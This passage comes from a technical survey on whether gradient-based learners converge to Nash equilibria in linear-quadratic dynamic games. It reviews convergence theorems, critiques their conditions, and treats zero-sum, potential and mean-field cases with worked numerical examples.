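If the guiding gains are stabilising and ρ is large enough, policy gradient provably converges from nearby starting points to an equilibrium of the modified game. The guiding gains need not be an equilibrium of the original game, but the solution moves towards them as ρ grows, so choosing them badly leads to a poor result. In the experiment, a weight of 0.001 was enough to stop the cycle, and the players' gains ended close to the true equilibrium even though the guiding gains were deliberately wrong.

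The required weight can be much larger. In the game with a = 5, suppose the guide equals the equilibrium with equal gains. The penalty then changes the negative eigenvalue to −1.54 + 2.23ρ, so ρ must exceed 0.69 before this equilibrium attracts the learners. Choosing that guide also requires knowing the equilibrium in advance.

Chu and colleagues studied players who, instead of following gradients, repeatedly estimate a model from their own observations and respond to it as if there were no other players. In numerical experiments, these players could also oscillate without end when the equilibrium was not globally stable.

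No known general method guarantees that players reach equilibrium in infinite-horizon games. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026), which studies equilibria between cautious players, cites the 2019 failure and notes that no known algorithm reaches such an equilibrium from an arbitrary start. Results are better for finite-horizon games. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) contrasts the 2019 failure with the proof by Hambly and colleagues that natural policy gradient can converge to an equilibrium from distant starts.

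## When is gradient learning proved to converge?

Simultaneous natural policy gradient has been proved to converge to the unique equilibrium in finite-horizon games where the players influence one another only weakly. Each player learns a separate gain for every time step. The best-known proof, from 2023, also requires random noise in the system, although noise does not affect the exact updates. There is no comparable theorem for infinite-horizon games with no special structure in the players' interests. Guan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the general convergence properties of policy gradient in such games remained unclear.

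### The 2023 theorem

Hambly and colleagues consider a game of T steps with positive definite cost matrices. They assume that it has a unique feedback equilibrium and that both the starting state and the noise vary in every direction. In each round, every player updates its gains for all time steps at once:

K_i(t) ← K_i(t) − η ∇_t J_i Σ(t)⁻¹

Here ∇_t J_i is the gradient with respect to K_i(t), and Σ(t) is the covariance of the state at step t. As in the endless game, the gradient has the form 2E_i(t) Σ(t), now with

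E_i(t) = R_i K_i(t) − B_iᵀ P_i(t+1) A_cl(t)

where everyone's current gains determine P_i(t+1). The covariance therefore cancels, and the update is K_i(t) ← K_i(t) − 2η E_i(t).

A player's actual cost is a poor measure of progress, because it can be lower during learning than at the equilibrium. Hambly and colleagues instead evaluate each player's current gains against the others' equilibrium rules:

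D_i = J_i(K_i, others' equilibrium gains) − J_i(equilibrium)

D_i is never negative, and it is zero only when player i has its equilibrium gains.

The theorem requires the state to vary enough in every direction, relative to how strongly the players affect each other. In symbols, the condition is

ν⁵ / ‖Σ*‖ > 20 (N − 1)² T² n b⁴ J̄⁴ G² / (q² r²)

where

- ν is the smallest eigenvalue of the starting covariance E[x(0) x(0)ᵀ] and the noise covariance W,
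- Σ* is the state covariance at equilibrium, summed over time,
- n is the number of state components and b is the largest norm of any B_i,
- q and r are the smallest eigenvalues of any Q_i and any R_i,
- J̄ is the highest equilibrium cost of any player plus D₀, the largest D_i at the start,
- G = 1 + ρ² + … + ρ^(2(T−1)), where ρ is the larger of the greatest ‖A_cl(t)‖ at equilibrium and a number just above 1, plus N b √(T D₀ / (ν r)) + 1/(20T²).

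If the condition holds and η is small enough, each round multiplies the sum of the D_i by at most 1 − αη, where

α = ν r / ‖Σ*‖ − 20 (N − 1)² T² n b⁴ J̄⁴ G² / (ν⁴ q² r)

This is *linear convergence*, meaning the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round. The sum falls below ε within at most log(initial sum / ε) / (αη) rounds.

### How the proof works

The proof compares the progress each player would make against opponents at equilibrium with the damage done by opponents who are still learning.

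1. Suppose first that the others already use their equilibrium rules. Then D_i is at most ‖Σ*‖/r times the sum over t of the squared entries of E_i(t). This property, *gradient dominance*, means that a player far from its lowest cost always has a large gradient, although the cost is not convex. With a small enough step, player i would reduce D_i by at least the fraction η ν r / ‖Σ*‖.
2. D_i also limits how far player i's gains are from equilibrium. It is at least ν r / T times the square of the sum over t of ‖K_i(t) − K_i*(t)‖.
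3. In reality the others are still learning, so player i follows a somewhat wrong E_i(t). The error is at most a constant times the others' total distance from equilibrium, which step 2 bounds in terms of their D_j.
4. Adding up over all players gives the two terms of α. The first is the guaranteed progress, and the second is the most that the players' influence on one another can undo.

The condition says that α is positive. Since the D_i then stay within their initial bound, the same argument applies in every later round.

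### What the condition requires

Checking the condition requires knowing the equilibrium costs, the equilibrium covariance and how far the starting gains are from equilibrium, so one can check it only after solving the game.

Hambly and colleagues write that a larger ν makes the left side larger and the right side smaller, so enough noise satisfies the condition. But noise also raises costs. Multiplying both the starting covariance and W by the same number c multiplies ν, Σ* and all the costs by c and leaves ρ unchanged. Both sides of the condition then grow by a factor of c⁴, so scaling all the randomness together doesn't affect whether the condition holds.

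One can even derive a limit that does not involve noise. The state covariance is at least ν in every direction at every step, so ‖Σ*‖ is at least (T + 1)ν and J̄ is at least q n (T + 1)ν. Since G is at least T, the condition can hold only if

b² q / r < 1 / (√20 (N − 1) n^(5/2) T² (T + 1)^(5/2))

For two players, two steps, a scalar state and weights of 1, b must be below 0.06, whereas the two-step example at the start had b = 1. The players must therefore have very little influence on the state, and this limit falls quickly as the game gets longer.

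Hambly and colleagues give two numerical examples that they say satisfy the condition, with horizons of 2 and 1 and B matrices of norm about 0.05. Recalculated from the published numbers, the right side is roughly 500 times the left in the first example and 200 times in the second, so neither satisfies it. The first exceeds even the noise-free limit. Their argument for large populations is sounder. If each player's influence shrinks like 1/N while the other quantities stay bounded, the right side shrinks like 1/N² and the condition eventually holds.

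The paper also states a theorem for the ordinary policy gradient, but no game can satisfy its assumptions. One assumption requires ν² to exceed a sum that includes 5(J̄/q)². Two of the paper's lemmas imply that J̄/q is at least ν, so that sum is at least 5ν².

### Why noise cannot change the exact updates

Hambly and colleagues state in their abstract that adding noise leads to convergence in situations where policy gradient may otherwise fail. In the introduction they suggest that noise helps the players "escape from traps". With exact natural gradients, it cannot do so. Stacking the players' E_i(t) turns the update into

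K(t) ← K(t) − 2η (Φ(t) K(t) − g(t))

where Φ(t) and g(t) are the matrices from the backward recursion, built from the current P_i(t+1). Neither W nor the starting covariance appears. Two runs with the same initial gains and step size therefore pass through exactly the same gains, even if one system is noiseless and the other very noisy.

This form also makes it simpler to show that exact natural gradient, with small enough step sizes, reaches the equilibrium from any initial gains if all eigenvalues of every Φ(t) at the equilibrium have positive real parts. At the last control step, the P_i(T) are the fixed final weights, so Φ and g are constant and the update is linear. These gains therefore converge from every start if Φ(T−1) meets the eigenvalue condition. Once they have settled, the P_i(T−1) settle too, and the same reasoning applies one control step earlier.

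When the state is a single number, this always holds, because one can rescale Φ(t) into a symmetric positive definite matrix. In the equal-player game with a = 5, natural gradient with small enough step sizes therefore converges in a finite game of any length. In the endless game, the learners move away from the equilibrium with equal gains. The finite game differs because each player has a separate gain for each step. The last gains do not depend on the earlier ones, so they can settle first. This cannot happen in the endless game, where each player uses one gain for all steps.

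A finite horizon and a unique equilibrium do not guarantee that gradient learning converges. The one-step game with two state components, which had no equilibrium at an effort weight of 1, has a unique one at 0.9. But Φ then has eigenvalues 3.9 and −0.1, and the negative eigenvalue makes equal and opposite errors in the two players' gains grow by a factor of 1 + 0.2η each round, however small the step size η is. Noise does not change this either.

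Noise does affect the ordinary gradient, which keeps the factor Σ(t). Without noise, the state may vary little in some directions or at late steps, which slows learning there. Noise in every direction also keeps Σ(t) from being singular, so the players can stop only at an equilibrium. But noise cannot make a repelling equilibrium of a finite game attractive. Near the equilibrium, the eigenvalues of the ordinary gradient's Jacobian are twice the products of the eigenvalues of Φ(t) and Σ(t). Those of Σ(t) are positive, so they change the speed of learning but not the signs of the Jacobian's eigenvalues.

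### The experiments

Hambly and colleagues reran one of the two games in which Mazumdar and colleagues had reported cycling, the one with A = [[0.588, 0.028], [0.570, 0.056]]. They used a 10-step game instead of an endless one, the natural gradient instead of the ordinary one, and noise with variances from 0 to 10. With a step size of 0.1 and starting gains within 0.25 of the equilibrium, both players' D_i fell below 0.5 percent of their equilibrium costs within 1,000 rounds at every noise level. This happened even with zero noise, so noise cannot explain the success.

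Player 2's error rose to a sharp peak before it fell, and the peak was lower with more noise. Given the same starting gains, the players follow the same path at every noise level. The measured error differs because noise changes both D_i and the equilibrium cost that the researchers divide it by.

The theorem does not cover this game, because it limits b²q/r to about one millionth and the actual value is 2. The two possible starting states are also so similar that ν cannot exceed 0.0012, whatever the noise. Noise above that level only raises the costs and makes the condition harder to meet.

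They also reported that a noiseless run diverged, but converged after they changed the step size or starting gains. The eigenvalues of Φ suggest another reading because they are 1.17 and 0.011 at the last control step, so one part of the error shrinks very slowly.

| Greatest initial distance | Step sizes of players 1 and 2 | Rounds run | Rounds for the slowest last-step error to halve | Reported result |
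|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1, 0.1 | 5,000 | 310 | converges |
| 0.42 | 0.001, 0.001 | 10,000 | 31,000 | diverges |
| 0.42 | 0.001, 0.01 | 20,000 | 6,700 | converges |
| 0.16 | 0.001, 0.001 | 100,000 | 31,000 | converges |

The failed run lasted only a third of the time needed to halve this error, while each of the others lasted at least three times as long as needed. Every Φ(t) in this game has positive eigenvalues, so exact updates with a step size of 0.001 should eventually converge. But while the gains at late steps are still wrong, the gains at early steps can move far away, so a run that would eventually converge can appear to diverge.

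Noise did help in a second experiment, but there the players estimated their gradients from simulated runs. In a five-step game with two players, learning diverged for noise variances up to 0.001, fluctuated widely at 0.01, and came within 5 percent of the equilibrium cost in 300 rounds at 0.1. Sampled natural gradient divides by an estimate of Σ(t). With the starting gains and no noise, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ(t) at the last control step is around a millionth, so dividing by it can magnify estimation errors about a million times. With a variance of 0.1, the eigenvalue is at least 0.1, so errors are magnified at most 10 times. Noise probably helped by making the estimates usable. Hambly and colleagues add that changing the step size and starting gains can also make the low-noise runs converge.

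In a third example, with three players and a horizon of 5, both the exact and the sampled method converged.

### Diagonal dominance

Zaman, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Independent RL for Cooperative-Competitive Agents*, replace the noise condition with a condition on effort costs. They study competing teams whose members cooperate, and reduce the problem to LQ games between teams by letting the number of members grow. If every team has at least M members, the resulting rules are an approximate equilibrium, where deviating can gain only an amount of order 1/M.

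Their condition is

r ≥ √(2m(N − 1)) b² p

where m is the number of state components and p is the largest norm of the equilibrium cost matrices at the next step. It should make Φ *diagonally dominant*, meaning that each player's own block outweighs the blocks that link it to the others. Each player's gradient then depends mainly on its own gain.

The algorithm follows the backward recursion. The players first run natural gradient on their gains for the last control step, fix the result, and then move back one step. At each step the designer chooses the distribution of the state, so its covariance does not need to be estimated. With exact gradients, each round multiplies the sum of the players' excess costs at that step by at most 1 − ηr/2. Zaman and colleagues show that errors of order ε in the gradient estimates lead to errors of order ε in the final gains.

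Fixing the late gains first also avoids the detours players take when they update all steps together. In a two-step test with two teams of 1,000 agents, the backward method converged faster and with less variance than natural gradient applied to both steps at once. With nine teams, a method based on a central evaluator overshot before settling, while the backward method's error fell steadily.

Zaman and colleagues criticise the 2023 condition because noise raises the costs on its right-hand side, and because it becomes harder to meet as the horizon grows. They prove that the 2023 condition implies their own. They point out that the new condition can be verified by direct computation, but p comes from the equilibrium, so verifying it again requires solving the game first.

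For general LQ games with many players, the square root makes the condition too weak. In the earlier one-step game with two state components, now with 500 copies of each player and a weight of 400 on effort, the condition holds because its right side is about 370. But Φ has the eigenvalue 400 − 500 = −100, so natural gradient moves away from the equilibrium. At a weight of 500, Φ is singular. The proof mistakenly omits a factor of N − 1 when it adds up the players' effects on one another.

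The stronger requirement r > (N − 1) b² p guarantees that exact natural gradient converges if the steps are small enough, because it keeps the real parts of all eigenvalues of Φ positive. Every game that satisfies the 2023 noise condition also satisfies this requirement, so exact natural gradient would converge in those games without any noise. A game can also violate the requirement and still converge. The two-step example violates it, but convergence is certain because the state is a single number.

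### Entropy-regularised costs

If the price of effort is too low for these conditions, one can change the costs. In *Policy Optimization finds Nash Equilibrium in Regularized General-Sum LQ Games* (2024), Zaman, Aggarwal and colleagues let each player choose its control at random from a distribution π_i that depends on the state. At each step, the player pays an extra

τ log(π_i(u_i | x) / μ(u_i))

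where μ is a standard normal distribution. On average this is τ times the *relative entropy*, which measures how far π_i is from μ. Players therefore pay for large average controls and also for making their controls too predictable.

The equilibrium rules are normal distributions with mean −K_i x and covariance

(I + 2(R_i + B_iᵀ P_i B_i)/τ)⁻¹

where P_i again refers to the next step. For a normal distribution with mean m, the relative entropy contains the term mᵀm/2. The average control therefore costs an extra (τ/2) mᵀm, and the gains K_i are exactly those of an ordinary LQ game with R_i + (τ/2) I in place of R_i. Random controls are useful for exploration, but the higher price of effort is what makes the equilibrium easier to find.

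Zaman and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique if

τ > 2 (N − 1) b² p

with b and p measured in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The added price τ/2 is then large enough on its own to make Φ diagonally dominant. The threshold depends on p, which depends on τ, so one cannot simply read it off from the game's data.

Their algorithm also works backwards through time, but it uses repeated best responses instead of gradient steps. At each time step, all players respond to the others' latest gains, and each round multiplies their total distance from the solution by at most 2(N − 1) b² p / τ. The number of rounds needed to reach an error of ε therefore grows like log(1/ε). The theorem requires τ to exceed the uniqueness threshold by a small margin, to allow for errors carried back from later steps.

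If τ is too small, the players can solve the game with τ + δ instead. No player can then lower its cost in the original game by more than a constant times δ. But δ must be large enough for τ + δ to reach the threshold, so the players cannot make this error arbitrarily small. The constant in the proof can also grow exponentially with the length of the game.

The one-step game that had no equilibrium at an effort weight of 1 illustrates the trade-off. Its final weights give a threshold of 11.7 for τ. With τ = 12, the effective effort weight is 7, and each round of best responses cuts the error to a quarter of its previous value, while the guarantee is only a cut to 0.97 of it. From x(0) = (1, 0), the average pushes are −0.07 and −0.23. If the players use these without the random part, their costs in the original game are 0.28 and 3.59, but player 2 could lower its cost to 2.61 by pushing harder.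 The random part would add 5.25 to each player's cost.

The threshold can be very large when the system is unstable. For the equal-player game with a = 5 and a horizon of 10, τ would have to be several trillion, even though exact natural gradient converges in this game without regularisation.

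## Which special structures make the game easier?

Three kinds of structure make the game easier. In a two-player zero-sum game, the terms that create saddles cancel. In a potential game, all players follow the gradient of one common function. In a large group of similar players, each player has little influence on the others. Each structure excludes a large part of the general problem. In particular, games in which all players act on a shared state, and each player's objective includes its own control effort but not the others', are never zero-sum and almost never potential games. The strongest learning results apply to games in which each player controls its own state.

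### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, player 2's cost is minus player 1's. Zhang and colleagues study the endless version, in which player 1 pays

xᵀQx + u_1ᵀR_1u_1 − u_2ᵀR_2u_2

at each step. Player 2 wants the state far from zero, and only the price of its own effort restrains it. Engineers use such games for robust control, where player 2 stands for the worst disturbance that the system might face.

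Because J_2 = −J_1, the Jacobian of the players' gradients has the form

J = [[M_1, N], [−Nᵀ, M_2]]

For any vector z = (z_1, z_2), the two coupling terms cancel in the product

zᵀJz = z_1ᵀM_1z_1 + z_2ᵀM_2z_2

As in any game, M_1 and M_2 have no negative eigenvalues at an equilibrium. If both are positive definite, every eigenvalue of J has a positive real part, so gradient learners that start nearby and take small steps converge to the equilibrium.

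For example, suppose the state follows x(t+1) = x(t) + u_1(t) + u_2(t), and player 1 minimises the sum over time of x² + u_1² − 5u_2² while player 2 maximises it. With controls u_i = −k_i x, the equilibrium gains are k_1 = 0.725 and k_2 = −0.145, so player 2 pushes the state away from zero. Player 1's cost from x(0) = 1 is 1.725, compared with 1.618 without player 2. The Jacobian J of the players' policy gradients, taken with respect to the gains, has eigenvalues 7.29 ± 4.14i at the equilibrium, so small errors in the gains spiral inwards when both players follow their gradients with small enough steps.

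This argument says nothing about distant starting points. Player 1's cost is not convex in its own gain, player 2's problem has the same defect, and a large joint step could destabilise the system. Zhang and colleagues therefore let one player finish learning before the other moves:

1. Hold K_2 fixed. Player 1 then faces an LQR problem with A − B_2K_2 in place of A and Q − K_2ᵀR_2K_2 in place of Q. Policy gradient finds its best response.
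2. Take one gradient step for player 2, assuming that player 1 will always give its best response.
3. If the step has taken K_2 too far, project it back onto a set where Q − K_2ᵀR_2K_2 is positive definite. This keeps the system stable.
4. Repeat.

They put player 2 in the outer loop because they could not guarantee stability with the roles reversed. The outer step can use the ordinary, natural or Gauss-Newton gradient, and all three converge to the equilibrium. Convergence is linear near the equilibrium, but the guaranteed rate farther away is sublinear, meaning the error shrinks more slowly than by any fixed factor per round. Zaman and colleagues mention another sequential method that needs no projection.

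Under the theorem, the equilibrium is unique if the game's Riccati equation has a smallest positive definite solution P, R_2 − B_2ᵀPB_2 is positive definite, and Q − K_2ᵀR_2K_2 is positive definite at the equilibrium. In the example, these conditions hold when the weight on u_2² is above 2. Below 2, the penalty on player 2's control is so small that player 2 can drive player 1's cost to infinity, whatever gain player 1 chooses.

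A zero-sum condition does not make games with three or more players easier, because any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who cannot act and whose cost is minus the sum of the other two players' costs.

### Games with a potential function

A game is a potential game if one function Π of all the gains satisfies

J_i(K_1, …, L, …, K_N) − J_i(K_1, …, K_i, …, K_N) = Π(K_1, …, L, …, K_N) − Π(K_1, …, K_i, …, K_N)

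for every player i and every change from K_i to L. Any minimum of Π is an equilibrium. If a player could lower its cost by changing alone, Π would fall by the same amount, which is impossible at a minimum. The function also helps with learning. Player i's cost and Π have the same gradient with respect to K_i, so players who follow their own gradients are together performing gradient descent on Π. With small enough steps, Π falls in every round, which rules out cycles.

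To test for a potential function, differentiate once more. Since ∂J_i/∂K_i = ∂Π/∂K_i for every player, and the order of differentiation does not matter,

∂²J_i/∂K_j∂K_i = ∂²J_j/∂K_j∂K_i

for every pair of players and all gains. In other words, J must be symmetric everywhere. Conversely, in a finite game, where any gains are allowed, one can integrate the players' gradients to recover Π whenever J is symmetric everywhere.

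The equal-player game with a = 5 fails this test. At the equilibrium where player 1 supplies most of the control, player 1's gradient is 21 times as sensitive to player 2's gain as player 2's gradient is to player 1's gain.

Hosseinirad, Salizzoni and colleagues (2023), in *On Linear Quadratic Potential Games*, show that the answer depends on what the players observe. In the two-step example, where both players push on one number, the open-loop game has the potential function

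Π = x(1)² + x(2)² + u_1(0)² + u_1(1)² + u_2(0)² + u_2(1)²

Π includes player 2's effort, but player 1's cost does not. When player 2 has a fixed plan, player 1 cannot change that effort, so any change in player 1's plan changes Π and player 1's cost by the same amount. Minimising Π gives the open-loop equilibrium, in which each player's first push is −4/11 and second push is −1/11. Under feedback, player 1's first push changes x(1), and player 2's second push depends on x(1). Player 1 can therefore change player 2's effort, which affects Π directly but not player 1's cost, so the two no longer change by the same amount.

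For two players and a state that is a single number, Hosseinirad and colleagues derive exact conditions for a finite-horizon game with feedback rules to be a potential game. From the second step on, both players must put the same weights on the state and on each control, including the other player's. Only the first-step weights may differ. A game of two or more steps in which each player puts weight only on its own control is therefore never a potential game under feedback rules. Two earlier papers had claimed that it was, but Hosseinirad and colleagues point out that this is true only of open-loop play.

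Hosseinirad and colleagues expect that more state components would relax the conditions only slightly, in ways that depend on A and the B_i, but they do not prove it. In the abstract of the 2025 *Automatica* version, they present the finding as one about two players with scalar states and controls.

If the players' costs are identical, gradient learning works as well as it does for the one-player LQR, but the game is then a team problem with no conflict of interest.

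Even without a full potential function, an equilibrium can sometimes be found by solving a one-player control problem, which takes much less computation than solving the game. For continuous time, Scarpa and Mylvaganam's *Open-loop and feedback LQ potential differential games for Multi-Agent Systems* gives sufficient conditions for constructing a control problem whose solution is an open-loop or feedback equilibrium. *Towards An Analytical Framework for Dynamic Potential Games* (2023) characterises continuous-time LQ potential games by a system of ordinary differential equations.

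### Players who see only their own state

More games have a potential function if each player controls a separate state and reacts only to that state:

x_i(t+1) = A_i x_i(t) + B_i u_i(t), with u_i(t) = −K_i(t) x_i(t)

Such rules are called *distributed* or decentralised. The players now affect one another only through their costs. Hosseinirad and colleagues prove that a finite game of this kind is a potential game if, for every pair i and j, both players put the same weight on the product of x_i and x_j and the same weight on the product of u_i and u_j. The other weights may differ, including the weight each player puts on its own effort.

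The potential function is a single quadratic cost. In its matrix, the weight on each player's own state comes from that player's cost, and the weight on each product of two players' states is the one that both players' costs share. This works because the remaining terms in player i's cost involve only other players' states and controls, which player i cannot influence.

One example is a formation of vehicles, where each vehicle tries to limit its fuel use and the errors in its distances from the others. If w_ij is the weight vehicle i puts on the error in its distance from vehicle j, the game has a potential function when w_ij = w_ji. Another example is a market in which each firm sells from its own stock and the price falls with total sales.

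Hosseinirad and colleagues also state that every such game has an equilibrium. Their proof treats the matrix of the potential function as positive semidefinite, but this does not follow from their conditions. The earlier one-step game with no equilibrium is a counterexample. Each player controls one of its two state components, and both put the same weight on the product of the components, so the game has a potential function Π. Its state matrix, [[1, 2], [2, 1]], has the eigenvalue −1. If the state starts at (1, 2), the effort weight is 1 and the players push by s and −s, then Π = 13 + 2s, which falls without limit as s becomes more negative, so Π has no minimum. The existence proof works if one also assumes that the state matrix is positive semidefinite and makes the counterpart assumption for effort.

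Even then, finding an equilibrium can be hard. Hosseinirad and colleagues show that a player's best response depends on another player's rule only if their initial states are correlated. Without correlation, each player can solve its own LQR problem separately. Correlation lets a player infer something about the other states from its own. How much it can infer at a given step depends on everyone's earlier gains, so the gains can no longer be computed by working backwards from the last step.

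Gradient descent on Π, with suitable steps, still converges to a point where the gradient is zero. But restricting each player to its own state removes the property that made such points optimal in the LQR, so some of them may not be equilibria. Hosseinirad and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to rules that ignore earlier states, and leave a reliable method for computing an equilibrium as an open problem.

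### Nearly potential games

Plank and Zhang avoid this difficulty by assuming that the players' starting states and noise are independent and by allowing rules with a constant term. They also allow pairs of players to care about each other unequally. In their continuous-time game, player i's control is the average rate of change of its own state x_i. Its cost is the expected value of

the integral from 0 to T of [u_i² + xᵀQ_i x], plus γ_i (x_i(T) − d_i)²

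where x contains all the players' states and d_i is player i's final target.

Write Q_i(i,j) for the weight in player i's cost that links its own state to player j's. The constant

C_Q = the maximum over i of [the sum over j ≠ i of |Q_i(i,j) − Q_j(j,i)|]

measures how far the players are from treating one another symmetrically. If C_Q = 0, the game has an exact potential function. Otherwise it is an *α-potential game*: when one player changes its rule, the change in its cost differs from the change in a common function Φ by at most α. Plank and Zhang prove that one can take

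α = (V + 3M²) C_Q

where V bounds the integral of any player's variance over time and M² bounds the integral of its squared average position. A minimum of Φ is then an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can save more than α by deviating.

Suppose three players want to be near one another, and player i incurs a penalty of w_ij (x_i − x_j)² for its distance from player j. Then Q_i(i,j) = −w_ij. The weights could be as follows.

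| Pair | Weight of the lower-numbered player | Weight of the higher-numbered player | Difference | Weight in Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The differences add up to 1 for player 1, 2 for player 2 and 1 for player 3, so C_Q = 2. The function Φ uses the average of each pair's two weights. If the game has length 1, every average position stays within 1 of zero and every variance stays below 0.1, then α is 3.1 × 2 = 6.2. This guarantee is weak because player 3's cost for its distance from the others could never exceed 4.2.

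The learning method uses rules of the form

u_i = −K_i(t) (x_i − m_i(t)) + G_i(t)

where m_i(t) is the average of player i's own state at time t. The plan G_i determines the path of this average, and the gain K_i corrects random deviations from it. Because the players' states are independent, the expected product of two players' states is the product of their averages. Each cost therefore splits into two parts:

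- The part that depends on K_i involves only player i's own variance. Choosing K_i is a one-player problem.
- The part that depends on the G_i involves only the average paths. The players interact only here, and the problem is an open-loop game, which is quadratic in the plans.

All players update at once, each using its own natural gradient for K_i and ordinary gradient for G_i. When C_Q = 0, these updates are gradient descent on Φ. Plank and Zhang assume that the matrix of Φ is positive semidefinite, which always holds for costs based on distances between players. The part of Φ that depends on the plans is then strongly convex, and the part that depends on the gains satisfies a form of gradient dominance. The players converge linearly to an equilibrium from any bounded starting gains. If all players use the same step size η for the plans, each round multiplies the squared error in the plans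 by at most 1 − 2η.

If the step sizes can stay fixed as the number of players N grows, the computation needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to N. But the largest step size the theorem allows shrinks as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of Φ grows. If every player puts a weight of 1 on every other player, this eigenvalue equals N, so games with more players need smaller steps and more rounds.

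When C_Q is positive, each player's gradient differs slightly from that of Φ. Plank and Zhang add a limit on the size of the plans and prove linear convergence to an approximate equilibrium. After enough rounds, no player can lower its cost by more than ε + δ by switching to another own-state rule within set bounds on its mean and variance. More rounds make ε arbitrarily small but do not reduce δ, which contains α, a quantity proportional to C_Q, and terms of order N C_Q². These all vanish as the number of players N grows if the difference between any two players' weights on each other shrinks faster than N^(−1.5).

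In the experiments, ten players started at 5, 4, …, −4 with final targets of −4, −3, …, 5, so they had to move past one another. Each put a weight of 0 or 1 on its distance from every other player. The players learned for 40 rounds with a step size of 0.1, estimating their gradients from 20,000 simulated runs. On ten random symmetric networks, both the gains and the plans converged linearly until sampling error dominated.

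Plank and Zhang then generated asymmetric networks in which each player cared about each other player with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The players still converged to the exact equilibrium, with about the same final accuracy, although they used the method without a limit on the plans. Plank and Zhang conclude that their error bound is conservative.

The gradient for K_i depends only on player i's own coefficients, so asymmetry does not affect its update. For the plans, let H be the matrix whose row i contains the weights Q_i(i,1), …, Q_i(i,N). If the smallest eigenvalue of (H + Hᵀ)/2 is above −π²/(4T²), the players' combined step always has a positive component towards a single equilibrium. With exact gradients and a small enough shared step size, the players then converge to it linearly, even without a potential function. For T = 1 the limit is about −2.47. The smallest eigenvalue is −0.06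 in the three-player example, and it cannot be below −2.25 for ten players with weights of 0 or 1, so every network in the experiments meets the condition.

These are equilibria among players who cannot observe one another. A player who could observe the others' random movements would usually want to react to them. The results also depend on each player affecting only its own state, so they do not apply to games like the two-agent example.

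In *On the Upper Bound of Near Potential Differential Games*, Varga (2024) bounds how far the state's path in an LQ differential game can depart from that of a nearby potential game. The bound is proportional to the distance between the two games.

### Many similar players

In some games, each of N players cares about the group's average state, and a player who changes its own state by 1 changes the average by only 1/N. A *mean-field game* is the limit in which this influence is zero. Each player treats the path of the average as given and solves a one-player problem. The path must equal the average that results when everyone does this. The number of unknowns does not grow with the number of players.

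A one-step game shows the size of the error. Every player starts at 1 and moves to x_i(1) = 1 + u_i. It pays

u_i² + (x_i(1) + m)²

where m is the average of all the x_i(1). A player who ignores its own influence on m sets u_i = −(x_i(1) + m). If everyone does so, m = 1 − 2m, which gives m = 1/3 and a cost of 0.889 each. A player who takes its influence into account pushes harder by a factor of 1 + 1/N, so the exact equilibrium has m = 1/(3 + 2/N).

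| Number of players | Average m at the exact equilibrium | Saving for one player who departs from the mean-field rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.0020 |
| 100 | 0.331 | 0.000022 |
| Limit | 0.333 | 0 |

The error in m shrinks like 1/N. The amount a player could save by switching to its best control shrinks like 1/N², because a small departure from the best control has only a second-order effect on cost. This saving shrinks more slowly if starting states are random and players can observe the average. If the starting states are independent with variance σ², the actual average differs from its predicted value by an amount of order 1/√N, and a player who sees the actual average can save about σ²/(8N). The error in the games between large teams that Zaman and colleagues studied is also of order 1/N.

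Taking the limit does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists or is unique. Suppose instead that each player wants to be at twice the average and minimizes u_i² + (x_i(1) − 2m)². In the mean-field game, the average control then equals m, so consistency requires m = x̄(0) + m, where x̄(0) is the average starting state. If x̄(0) = 0, every value of m is an equilibrium, and otherwise there is none. The finite game always has exactly one equilibrium, with m = N x̄(0)/2. If x̄(0) = 0, this equilibrium is m = 0, one of the infinitely many mean-field equilibria. For any other x̄(0), |m| grows without bound as N increases.

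Finite games can show which mean-field equilibria are relevant. *Convergence for Linear Quadratic Potential Mean Field Games* (Cecchin and Dianetti, 2026) studies continuous-time games whose mean-field limit has a potential function and possibly several equilibria. As N grows, the average state in open-loop equilibria of the N-player game can converge only to an optimal path of a related one-player control problem. A mean-field equilibrium that does not solve this problem therefore cannot be such a limit.

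The approximation also requires each player's influence on every other player to vanish, which excludes even large networks in which a player has a few close neighbours. Plank and Zhang's bound requires only that the difference between two players' weights on each other become small.

For a finite group of identical players, one can sometimes avoid the approximation. If the players interact only through averages and all use the same rule

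u_i = −K (x_i − x̄) − L x̄

then each player's deviation from the average x̄ evolves separately from x̄ itself. There are only two gain matrices to find, whatever the number of players. In 2020, Roudneshin, Arabneydi and Aghdam proved that policy gradient converges when players interact through the group's aggregate state and action. According to Zaman and colleagues, the result covers endless games between players with the same dynamics and costs. It shows that the equilibrium is unique and that policy gradient converges to it globally.

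Having identical players does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. Suppose two players have states that move as x_i(t+1) = 5x̄(t) + 2u_i(t), and each has stage cost x̄² + u_i². The average state x̄ then follows x̄(t+1) = 5x̄(t) + u_1(t) + u_2(t). This is the equal-player game with a = 5, which has three equilibria. The uniqueness result must therefore rely on a further restriction, such as requiring all players to use the same gains.

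That restriction also matters for learning because this game's equal-gain equilibrium is a saddle, which gradient learners reach only if their gains stay exactly equal.

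## Can players learn without knowing the game or seeing each other?

Players can approach an equilibrium without knowing the system, and under strong conditions even without knowing that other players exist. Learning is easiest when players pool their data or agree on who experiments when. Players who are unaware of one another can each fit a one-player model to what they observe, and their rules still converge if the equilibrium is stable enough, but otherwise may cycle forever.

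### Learning from shared data

If someone records the state and every player's control at each step, the players can estimate A and all the B_i by least squares and use the estimates in any method for known games. But the players must experiment. If they all follow u_i = −K_i x exactly, the controls are fixed linear functions of the state, and only the closed-loop matrix can be estimated from the data. In the two-agent example with a = 1, the state shrinks to 29 percent of its size at each step in equilibrium. A system with a = 0.29 in which the controls have no effect would produce the same record. If the players add small, independent random perturbations to their controls, they can estimate A and each B_i separately.

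Chu and colleagues note that earlier methods for unknown systems need either data from every player or an exploration scheme that all players follow. These methods include the data-driven versions of the Lyapunov and Riccati iterations by Nortmann, Monti and colleagues, and the sampled natural gradient method of Hambly and colleagues.

The sampled gradient replaces calculus with trial and error. In each round, player i does the following for every time step t, while the other players keep their current gains:

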